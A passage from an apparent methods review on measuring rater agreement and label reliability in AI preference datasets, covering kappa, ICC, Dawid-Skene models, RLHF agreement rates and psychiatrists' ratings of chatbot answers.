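| 73% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 93% |
| 82% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 97% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 99% |

Fairly accurate experts can still look unreliable by the usual bands for kappa, because two experts agree only when both are right or both are wrong. Kappa also describes individual experts, and a panel's majority label is more reliable than one expert's label. A kappa of 0.46 counts as moderate, but if the assumptions hold, the majority label of three such experts is wrong on only 7% of items.

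Those assumptions often fail, and the most serious problem is shared error. Two experts whose errors have a correlation of ρ agree with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q)(1 − ρ), so agreement rises with ρ even though accuracy does not change. In the half-easy, half-hard dataset, where q is 0.9 on easy items and 0.5 on hard ones, the experts agree on 82% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. From this agreement rate, the formula gives q = 0.78 and a majority of three that is right 88% of the time. The true figures are 0.70 and 73.6%, so the project would get about 26 wrong labels per hundred instead of the 12 it expected.

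Differences in accuracy between experts cause a smaller error in the opposite direction. Three independent experts with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have an average pairwise agreement of 56%, which implies a q of 0.67, but their average accuracy is 0.70.

Agreement also can't distinguish experts who are right 76% of the time from experts who are wrong 76% of the time, because both accuracies solve the equation. Assuming the higher accuracy is reasonable for specialists in their own field, but the assumption fails on the items with convincing invented citations. Low agreement doesn't prove incompetence either. If "correct" means the majority view of a profession that splits 55 to 45 on every item, two members drawn at random agree only 50.5% of the time, however well they know their subject.

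Finally, the square root magnifies sampling error when agreement is close to 50%. If the true agreement could be anywhere from 58% to 68%, the implied q rises from 0.70 to 0.80 across that range, and the error rate of a three-expert majority falls from 22% to 10%.

### Scores and the reliability of an average

Some panels score each output, for example from 1 to 5, and derive the preference from the scores. The usual statistic here is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. Let V_items be the variance between items, V_raters the variance that arises because some experts are stricter than others, and V_rest everything else. Then

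ICC for one rater = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_rest),

ICC for the average of k raters = V_items / (V_items + (V_raters + V_rest)/k).

With variances of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, one rater has an ICC of 0.33 and the average of three has an ICC of 0.60.

Analysts estimate these quantities from mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, in which three evaluators scored 132 answers to dental patients' questions, gives the formulas. With MSB for the mean square between items, MSR for that between raters, MSE for the residual, k raters and n items, they are

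ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSR − MSE)/n],

ICC(2,k) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (MSR − MSE)/n].

The first is for one rater and the second for the panel average. Both count differences in strictness as error. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses a version for a fixed panel, ICC(3,1) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (k − 1)MSE], which excludes these differences. In the example it would be 0.40. This version suits preferences better when the same expert scores both outputs, because an expert who marks everything down by a point still prefers the same output.

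The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the panel:

ICC of k raters = k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁),

where ICC₁ is the value for one rater. From the single-rater ICC of 0.269 that Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, measured for psychiatrists, three raters give 0.525. Ten would give 0.79, so a target of 0.80 needs eleven.

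Published pairs of single-rater and average ICCs fit this formula almost perfectly because both are calculated from the same mean squares, so the fit isn't evidence for the formula. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, for example, the ICC for accuracy was 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the average of three, exactly as predicted. *Better Together*, which applied a quality rubric to intelligence reports, is a better test because it compares panels of different sizes. Pairs of raters averaged an ICC of 0.498, from which Spearman–Brown predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen. The observed values were 0.608 and 0.897. However, all of these panels came from the same fifteen people, so the raters had the same training and any blind spots that came with it.

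For two-way votes with balanced labels, Fleiss' kappa nearly equals the single-rater ICC, so the formula also gives the reliability of a soft label (the panel's vote share). If pairs of experts agree on 73% of items (a kappa of 0.46), the soft label from a five-person panel has a reliability of 0.81.

High reliability means that a second panel of the same kind would give similar averages, not that either panel is right. Spearman–Brown reliability approaches 1 as the panel grows, whereas the effective number of votes never exceeds 1/ρ. The two formulas have the same form, but in Spearman–Brown, what the raters share is counted as signal, while the effective number applies to errors they share. If all the raters overrate long answers, this shared bias raises their ICC.

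### Estimating each expert's accuracy

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each expert's error rate without an answer key. It relies on the circular but workable idea that good experts tend to vote for the right label, and that the right label tends to be the one they vote for.

In their model every item has a hidden true answer. Each expert has a *confusion matrix*, a table with the chance of each possible vote for each possible true answer. Once the true answer is fixed, the experts' votes are independent. The calculation goes like this:

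1. Take the majority label of each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each expert's votes with the provisional answers, and fill in that expert's confusion matrix. Also count how common each answer is.
3. For each item, multiply the share of answer A by the chance that each expert would have voted as they did if A were true. Do the same for B, and rescale the two products so that they sum to one. The result is the probability that each answer is the true one.
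4. Go back to step 2, but count each item in proportion to these probabilities. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

If an expert is equally accurate whichever output is better, a single number, the expert's accuracy q, replaces the confusion matrix. Step 3 then becomes the weighted majority vote for experts of known accuracy, where each expert's weight is the log odds of being correct, log(q/(1 − q)).

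A full confusion matrix can also correct a bias, but only a bias towards particular labels. If the labels are "first output" and "second output", the method can detect an expert who favours the first output. To detect a preference for length, the project would have to recode the same votes as "longer" and "shorter".

Three raters are the minimum. To see why, let s = 2q − 1, so that a coin-tosser has s = 0 and a perfect expert has s = 1. For two independent experts with different accuracies, the agreement formula becomes

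2a₁₂ − 1 = s₁s₂.

Two experts supply one such equation with two unknowns. If they agree on 74% of items, their accuracies might be 0.8 and 0.9, or 1.0 and 0.74, and no number of further items will settle which. A third expert brings the total to three equations and three unknowns. Writing c for 2a − 1, the solution for the first expert is

s₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃,

and the other two follow by swapping the numbers. One still has to assume that the experts mostly do better than chance, since reversing all three signs fits equally well.

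Three experts are also just enough to estimate full confusion matrices. There are seven unknowns: six error rates and one number for how common each answer is. The experts' votes can fall into eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven free numbers, so nothing is left over to test the model. If the experts share errors, the method will usually still fit the votes perfectly and report the wrong accuracies. Adding a fourth expert leaves six numbers for testing the model.

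Another option is to use examples with known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to only two raters, both language models, and set the starting values from 400 human-labelled examples.

### A worked panel

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) gives enough detail to try the method on a real panel. Three software engineers and three computer science researchers compared pairs of conversations between an AI agent and a simulated customer, choosing the one that was friendlier, clearer or better at solving the problem. They worked in two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs. In the first panel, annotators 1 and 2 agreed on 81.3% of pairs, annotators 1 and 3 on 65.3%, and annotators 2 and 3 on 70.7%. The paper does not estimate individual accuracies, so the calculation that follows is not taken from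 it.

The three values of c are 0.627, 0.307 and 0.413. Putting them into the formula gives accuracies of about 0.84, 0.96 and 0.72 for annotators 1, 2 and 3. The corresponding weights are 1.67, 3.17 and 0.97. Annotators 1 and 3 have a combined weight of 2.63, less than annotator 2's 3.17, so the weighted vote matches annotator 2's vote on every item.

Following annotator 2 instead of the majority would reverse only five of the 75 labels. The panel was unanimous on 44 pairs. On the other 31, annotator 3 was outvoted 17 times, annotator 1 nine times and annotator 2 five times. Even if the estimated accuracies were exactly right, the switch would raise label accuracy only from 94% to 96%.

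With 75 pairs, each estimated accuracy has a standard error of about six percentage points. The 95% ranges are roughly 72% to 96% for annotator 1, 83% to 100% for annotator 2 and 61% to 84% for annotator 3, and all three overlap. A single item is enough to change the voting rule. Annotator 3 was the lone dissenter on 17 pairs and annotator 2 on five. If annotator 2 had been the dissenter on one of those 17 pairs instead, the estimate for annotator 2 would fall to 93% and the other two could outvote annotator 2 again. If annotator 3 had been the dissenter on two of the five pairs instead, the formula would put annotator 2's accuracy at 103%.

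The problem is clearer in the second panel, where the agreement rates were 66.7%, 65.3% and 56.0%. The same formulas give estimated accuracies of 96% for annotator 1 and 68% and 67% for the other two, so one person would again decide everything. But this result depends on the 56.0%, which is 42 pairs out of 75 and could easily come from two people who agree no more often than chance. As that rate approaches 50%, the formula for annotator 1 divides by a number close to zero.

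So neither panel gives a good reason to abandon the simple majority. Four times as many shared items would halve the standard errors, but in most expert projects the same people judge few items in common. With only three raters, the votes also can't be used to test whether the raters' errors are independent, so annotator 2 might look accurate only because they share some errors with annotator 1 and others with annotator 3.

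### Newer models of raters

Weighting does help when raters differ a lot and there are enough votes to measure the differences. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote did. Some of the annotators in that test were adversarial, and without them the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. A cruder rule, which raised an annotator's weight after each agreement with the consensus, did much worse than Dawid–Skene. Expert and mediocre annotators both eventually reached the maximum weight, because both agreed with the consensus more often than not.

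Error is harder to estimate from small datasets. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined scores from panels of five language-model judges and compared the results with human ratings. On 50 items with randomly drawn judges, Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average on all three benchmarks, because a five-point scale requires a 25-cell confusion matrix for each judge and many cells have hardly any data. Ahn's alternative gives each judge one number for sensitivity to quality and four thresholds for how that judge uses the scale, and it shrinks the sensitivity of uninformative judges towards zero. In the same test, it matched the plain average on one benchmark and slightly beat it on the other two, with rank correlations of 0.518 against 0.510 and 0.718 against 0.715. Two-way votes need fewer cells, so Dawid–Skene should do less badly with them, but the PADMÉ panels show that 75 items are still too few.

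Dawid–Skene normally uses its confusion matrices to choose the most probable answer for each item. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the matrices but scores each output by its probability of being correct, so an output with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.7. This score is a soft label that takes account of who cast the votes. The method is meant to keep the ranking of AI systems the same when some annotators drop out. Under majority vote, a single item decided by one vote can be enough to change the ranking when that happens.

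*STABLEVAL* gave the most stable rankings and majority vote the least stable on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with 65 annotators, about seven judgements per response and only 53% pairwise agreement. On a dataset about abusive conversations, where annotators agreed 84% of the time, every method ranked the systems identically. On a small set of medical summaries with few annotators, *STABLEVAL* was slightly less stable than both majority vote and Dawid–Skene. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that reliability estimates may be unstable with very few annotators, which is the usual situation for expert panels. In their simulations, Dawid–Skene came closer to the true answers than *STABLEVAL* did, so *STABLEVAL* is a better choice for ranking systems than for correcting individual labels.

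Other models drop the assumption that every item is equally hard. In GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, the chance of a correct vote is 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is close to zero, even the best expert is guessing. GLAD can therefore account for experts failing on the same hard items, but it adds an unknown for every item, and a panel of three provides only three votes to estimate it. It also can't detect the error when an invented citation fools nearly everyone, because the votes agree as they would on an easy item.

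All of these methods assume that each item has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe and found that it treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence. Too few votes was not the cause, since one of the two datasets had more than 100 ratings on every conversation. The same could happen on a panel of three to a specialist with a different but defensible standard. If the other two agree with each other, the specialist's estimated accuracy falls and their later votes count for less.

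A model can limit the damage by initially assuming that raters are similar and departing from that assumption only as evidence accumulates. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which ranks outputs from human pairwise votes on emotion, does something like this by giving every annotator the same initial reliability and using a prior to stabilize the estimate when votes are sparse. It describes the result as a model's estimate of reliability, not a measured accuracy. To measure accuracy, a project would have to test its experts on items with known answers.

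## How often raters agree in large preference datasets

Few preference datasets contain items with known answers, so most projects report how often their raters agreed rather than how often they were right. Published agreement rates for people comparing AI outputs range from 44% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from whose judgments each project compared, how it counted ties and how different the outputs were, and has little to do with how careful the raters were.

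### The early figures

Three papers that established preference training for language models reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%. Their models are obsolete, but later papers still use these figures as a reference point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained a model on people's choices between two summaries of the same text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely known instruction-following model. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) collected choices between two chatbot replies, which became the HH-RLHF dataset.

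| Project | Whose votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Summaries | Labellers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| InstructGPT | Labellers who made the training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| InstructGPT | A separate group of labellers | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

In the summary project, labellers seem to have agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other. But the margins of error overlap, and the team had kept only labellers who agreed with it often enough during paid training. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. In InstructGPT, a separate group of labellers agreed with each other more often than the training labellers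 did, although only the training labellers had passed a screening test.

Anthropic's 63% is the lowest figure. The company chose crowdworkers mainly by spot-checking their writing and did not filter them by agreement. The rate comes from about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly five points, and the team suspected this sample was unusually hard. However, HH-RLHF leaves out every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest available preference, so the closest calls were already excluded.

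The summary project allows a rough check of the formula that links agreement to accuracy. Where three labellers had judged the same pair, their majority label matched the researchers' label 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. The formula predicts 78%, so almost all of the expected gain appeared. The team still bought only one label for most comparisons because it preferred to label more comparisons.

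### How ties change the rate

Many projects let raters call a tie, and each counts ties differently. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives two agreement rates for its human judges: 63% on 721 pairs of votes with ties included, and 81% on the 479 pairs without a tie. These figures let us estimate how the votes were split. Both judges chose the same winner in about 388 pairs, opposite winners in 91, and a tie in 66, while only one of them called a tie in 176. Depending on how ties are counted, these votes produce four different agreement rates.

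| Way of counting | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A tie is a third answer, and only exact matches count | 63% |
| Half a point if only one person calls a tie | 75% |
| Only pairs in which both people chose a winner | 81% |
| Everything except opposite winners | 87% |

All four rules are in use. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) used the half-point rule and reported agreement of 0.72 on 119 examples. The gap between rules is wider in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people comparing research ideas written by AI systems matched exactly on 44.0% of items (95% range, 30% to 58%) but avoided opposite winners on 90.0%. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people who could choose either response or a tie. This is stronger agreement than 80% with two options, because random votes match less often with three.

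Agreement also depends on which outputs are compared. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), two experts agreed 89.8% of the time on one set of comparisons and 79.4% on another. The paper attributes most of the crowd's lower agreement to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That explanation fits the first set, where the crowd agreed with the experts only 72.8% and 77.8% of the time. In the second set, the crowd agreed with one expert 83.1% of the time, more often than the two experts agreed with each other. On MT-Bench, agreement between people and GPT-4 rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the competing models widened. A project can therefore raise its agreement rate by comparing a strong model with a weak one.

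### Which datasets keep the votes

Recounting ties requires the individual votes, which MultiPref and MT-Bench publish along with each voter's group. The summary data mostly have one vote per comparison, so few comparisons have multiple votes to recount. PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, assigned one participant to each conversation, so no two people rated the same item.

HelpSteer2 collected three to five judgements per pair but originally published only the combined scores. *Whose Gold?* treats the individual votes as lost, although Zhang and colleagues had already released them with the support of HelpSteer2's creators. The first public version also left out the pairs with the most disagreement, about 2,000 out of 12,000, so an agreement rate calculated from it would be too high.

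Zhang and colleagues used the individual votes to count "diverging" items, on which annotators disagreed about which output was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref items and 15% of HelpSteer2 items, at least one annotator found the first output significantly better and at least one other found the second significantly better. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises larger differences more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The two datasets aren't strictly comparable, since MultiPref's annotators compared the outputs directly and HelpSteer2's scored each one separately.

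### Crowdworkers and experts on the same items

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between outputs of six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each comparison. *Whose Gold?* uses this dataset to estimate how the labels would change if a project hired only crowdworkers or only experts.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. This includes items on which one expert named a winner and the other called a tie, so the figure is comparable to MT-Bench's 63% exact agreement, not its 81%. Two differing votes have no majority, which is partly why even-sized panels add little, and a rule is needed to set the label. To avoid choosing a rule, the main analysis uses only the 2,885 items (27.6%) on which both pools were unanimous. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 items. In the other disagreements, one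 pool chose a winner and the other a tie.

The results for MT-Bench are similar. Its authors and a group of recruited experts both rated 292 of its items, and each group was internally unanimous on the same 246. The two groups gave different labels to 30.5% of those 246 items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%, or only 21 items.

The tie-breaking rule changes the result considerably when applied to all of MultiPref. A and B are the two outputs, in the order the dataset lists them.

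| Label when a pool splits | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B before tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| A before tie before B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| B before tie before A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Split items left out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

Suppose both crowdworkers and one expert prefer B, and the other expert prefers A. Under the rule in the top row, the experts' label is A and the crowd's label is B, so the item counts as a reversal even though three of the four voters preferred B. Such cases are common because B wins 1.78 times as often as A in this dataset. Many of the reversals in the 29.8% therefore result from the rule.

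The 2.5% and 9.2% figures almost certainly describe the same roughly 265 items, which are 2.5% of 10,461 and 9.2% of 2,885. If every split counts as a tie, only unanimous pools can name a winner, so two pools can name opposite winners only when both are unanimous. *Whose Gold?* calls 9.2% a floor because unanimous items are easier than the rest. That is reasonable for a project that must pick a winner every time, but the relevant figure for a project that records splits as ties is 2.5%.

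It is less clear that the reversals come from a difference between crowdworkers and experts. If both groups had the same preferences, every voter were right 81.5% of the time independently of the others, and nobody called a tie, any two voters would agree on 70% of items. When both pairs were unanimous, they would still name opposite winners 9% of the time, because both voters in a pair sometimes make the same mistake. Putting one crowdworker and one expert in each pair and counting the reversals again would be a useful control, but *Whose Gold?* does not report one.

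*Whose Gold?* offers some evidence from AI judges of a real difference between expert and crowd preferences. Three language models agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Noisier expert labels would also lower any judge's agreement with the experts, but the paper rejects this explanation because the gap was smallest for the most consistent judge. That pattern rests on only three models, and all three were inconsistent, reversing their choice on 24% to 45% of items when the outputs swapped places. One judge matched its own earlier answers on only 47.2% of 500 items after a change in the output format alone.

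### Why six models kept their ranks

Replacing the expert labels with crowd labels moved the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The gap between any two models therefore changes by a typical 2.6 points. Two neighbours swap places if the change is larger than their gap and in the right direction. For m models with equal gaps of g points, treating each pair of neighbours as independent gives

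P(at least one swap) = 1 − [1 − Φ(−g/2.6)]^(m − 1),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. This reproduces the published probabilities. Spread over the same range of win rates, six models are 4.0 points apart and at least one pair swaps with probability 0.28. Ten models are 2.2 points apart, which gives 0.86, and twenty are 1.1 points apart, which gives 0.9997. There are more neighbours and each pair is closer together.

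*Whose Gold?* supports this extrapolation by resampling the items of the real six-model ranking, which also changed the order in 28% of trials. But the formula's 28% assumes five equal gaps of 4.0 points between the models. With the real gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, the formula gives 61%. The match is therefore weaker support than it looks, and the formula may overstate how much the pools move the models.

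If the typical change were half as large, the probability for ten models would fall from 86% to about 33%, but for twenty it would still be about 99%. The claim about large rankings is therefore much safer than the one about medium-sized rankings. A changed ranking may also differ from the original only in the order of two neighbouring models.

The pools disagreed about as often on closely matched models (48.1%) as on widely separated ones (51.4%). These figures count all items, using a rule to handle splits. A strong model can still produce an answer hardly better than a weak model's, so the gap between two models is a poor guide to whether a particular comparison is close.

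### The same person asked twice

People also disagree with their own earlier votes. In the three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, self-agreement was 68% across 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be between 57% and 79%, and the uncertainty is larger still because only ten people made them. Some of the 24 changed votes may not have been reversals, because the second vote could also be "about the same".

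Suppose each person has a settled preference and each vote matches it with the same probability. The formula that links agreement to accuracy then applies to two votes by one person, and 68% self-agreement means each vote matches the settled preference 80% of the time. Two people with identical preferences would also agree on only 68% of items, so the 72% or 73% agreement in the early OpenAI projects could arise without any difference in taste. This comparison is loose, since the participants in the 2026 study judged answers to their own questions. They may also have remembered their earlier choices, which would make them look more consistent than they were. The team responded by testing its reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 usable judgements.

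Self-agreement probably depends on what raters are asked. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that people gave stable ratings when they saw the same two responses again in reverse order, but they were rating how similar the responses were, not which was better.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, where people score replies on a 100-point scale. Among 683 cases in which one person scored nearly identical material twice, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%). One person gave the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, but this figure is doubtful. The appendix counts 14,576 inconsistent pairs with matching prompts, whereas the main analysis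 found only 44 in which the reply was identical too. Most of the 14,576 must therefore compare different replies to the same prompt, which people can have good reasons to score differently.

### The 18.6% of flipped harm labels

The same paper claims that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which US-based annotators judged how harmful it would be to answer each prompt. They never compared two model outputs, so the 18.6% is not an error rate for preference labels.

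Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. Language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, the team divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings. A high ratio can indicate careless rating, but an annotator who carefully separates mild from severe prompts on the same theme can also have one. Seven pairs of similar prompts provide more direct evidence. For the pairs that the team considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other.

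To estimate the effect on labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, the majority label changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. They also don't report how many labels change when drawing from a random half of the annotators, so the effect of removing inconsistent people can't be separated from the effect of having different ones.

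The more consistent half rates prompts as more harmful than the other half, by an average of 13.2 points. If the halves contribute equally, filtering out the less consistent one shifts the overall mean by about 6.6 points, not by more than 13 as the abstract states. Filtering would still make the labels stricter as well as more consistent, but this doesn't establish that the stricter labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

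### Published noise ratios

Some papers give a "noise ratio" for an entire dataset without asking anyone to vote again. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists five such ratios.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
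| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Pan and colleagues divided the number of flagged samples by the total. They report no human check of these samples, which they describe only as potentially noisy.

The method has a further problem with HH-RLHF. The dataset records which of two replies won, but Pan and colleagues treat reward modelling as scoring one reply at a time. Their count of 321,600 samples is about twice the number of comparisons that Anthropic collected, which suggests they split each pair into a winner and a loser. Output B in the blood-pressure tablet example would then carry a negative label because it lost to output A. A classifier given only B may reasonably predict that it is a good answer, and Cleanlab can flag the label even if every physician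 voted correctly. When winners and losers look much alike on their own, a classifier's predictions will contradict close to half of the labels. This effect may account for most of SHP's 48%.

HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF give each response its own score, which a classifier can predict more easily from that response alone. This probably explains more of the difference between the ratios than rater quality does. A low ratio also doesn't prove that the labels are right. If all the raters favour long answers, the classifier can learn the same bias and fail to flag the labels it affects.

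The 39% for HH-RLHF is also close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed, but those disagreements could come from mistakes by either group. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the crowdworkers' labels would be wrong, and if the two groups were equally accurate and erred independently, about 24% would be. This range comes from only 320 comparisons, but people did judge those replies a second time.

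## Clinicians and other professionals judging model outputs

Professionals don't always agree with each other more often than the labellers in the early preference datasets did. When psychiatrists, physicians and other specialists judge AI outputs, published agreement ranges from little better than chance to almost perfect. Much of that variation seems to come from what the researchers asked and how precisely they defined a good answer.

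### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues reached the most pessimistic conclusions of these studies. They wrote 90 messages that a person with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot, covering ten risks such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and substance use. Four language models answered each message. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their disagreements. They then rated all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each answer.

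| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
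| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the usual cutoff for "poor" reliability. The psychiatrists also disagreed more on answers about suicidal thoughts, where their ratings had a mean absolute deviation of 0.598 points, than on answers about ADHD, where it was 0.461, a gap of 0.137 (95% range, 0.024 to 0.256). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested topics, although the deviation for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. Each topic has only 36 answers, so the order of the topics near the top is not very informative. Disagreement also varied by model. On the topic of boundaries, the deviation was 0.921 for GPT-5's answers and 0.758 for Grok-4's, so a panel may not be as reliable on one model's outputs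 as on another's.

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the user close the chat. Rater C stressed culture and how much information about the user a chatbot lacks.

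The raters' different outlooks led to the most disagreement over boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI system and points to professional care. Rater C gave a high mark only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did so, and C gave a "2" to 332 of the 360 (92%). Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences are principled, that more calibration would only push experts to give up a defensible position, and that an average of the scores doesn't represent any expert's clinical judgement.

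The interviews make this believable for boundaries, but they are weaker evidence for the other factors. With one psychiatrist per outlook, nobody can separate an outlook from one person's rating habits. In the harm rubric, a 5 means "no foreseeable harm", so rater C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 are the most reassuring of the three. Jafari and colleagues instead take them to mean that C saw more danger than the others, and cite this as evidence that C's outlook was coherent. Either they misread the scale or rater C did, and if it was C, some of the measured disagreement comes from that mistake.

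The psychiatrists also rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed with themselves. They might have done so often. Borgohain and Mariathas, whose analysis comes below, cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same atypical breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### How much of the disagreement is strictness

The ICC in the table counts differences in strictness between psychiatrists as error, but these differences cancel when one psychiatrist compares two outputs. Low agreement on scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean equally low agreement on preferences.

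Differences in strictness alone could explain the negative alpha on boundaries, which looks like the strongest sign of deep conflict. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But suppose two raters give every answer a 4 and a third gives every answer a 2. Two of the three pairs disagree on each answer (67%), but two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool differ only 44% of the time, because both sometimes come from the same rater. Alpha is then 1 − 0.67/0.44 = −0.5, even though no rater's scores fall when another's rise. The raw counts fit this explanation. When rater A gave a 4 on boundaries, rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, hardly more than the 92% of 2s that C gave overall.

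The published figures allow a rough estimate of the ICC with differences in rater strictness removed. On boundaries, the variance of the three raters' means is 0.82. Rater A's scores have a variance of about 0.5 and rater C's a little over 0.2. Rater B's must be at least 0.25, given B's mean, and is unlikely to exceed 1.5. With these values, the ICC rises from 0.087 to between 0.18 and 0.31. On active listening, where the three means are close together, it can't rise above about 0.37. Removing differences in strictness thus raises the worst factor to about the level of the best ones, which is still low.

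If scores are roughly normally distributed and ρ is the ICC without strictness, two raters prefer the same output from a random pair with probability

P(same preference) = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An ICC of 0.087 would correspond to 53% agreement, and an ICC of 0.30 to 60%. At those rates, the psychiatrists' implied preferences would agree about as often as Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers (63%). That agreement is poor, but much better than a negative alpha suggests.

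Severe strictness can also hide a rater's preferences. Rater C gave so many answers a score of 2 that 85% of random pairs would tie on boundaries. C may well have preferred one of two tied answers, but the scores don't record it. Asking the same psychiatrists to compare answers directly would settle the matter, but this study didn't do that.

### Whether more psychiatrists would help

In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari argues that when experts disagree, a panel of ten or even 1,000 is no better than a panel of three, because averaging their scores doesn't lead to the truth. Members of the team had also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The article doesn't report how many answers they judged or how the researchers chose them, which matters because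 a few deliberately contested examples would split any audience.

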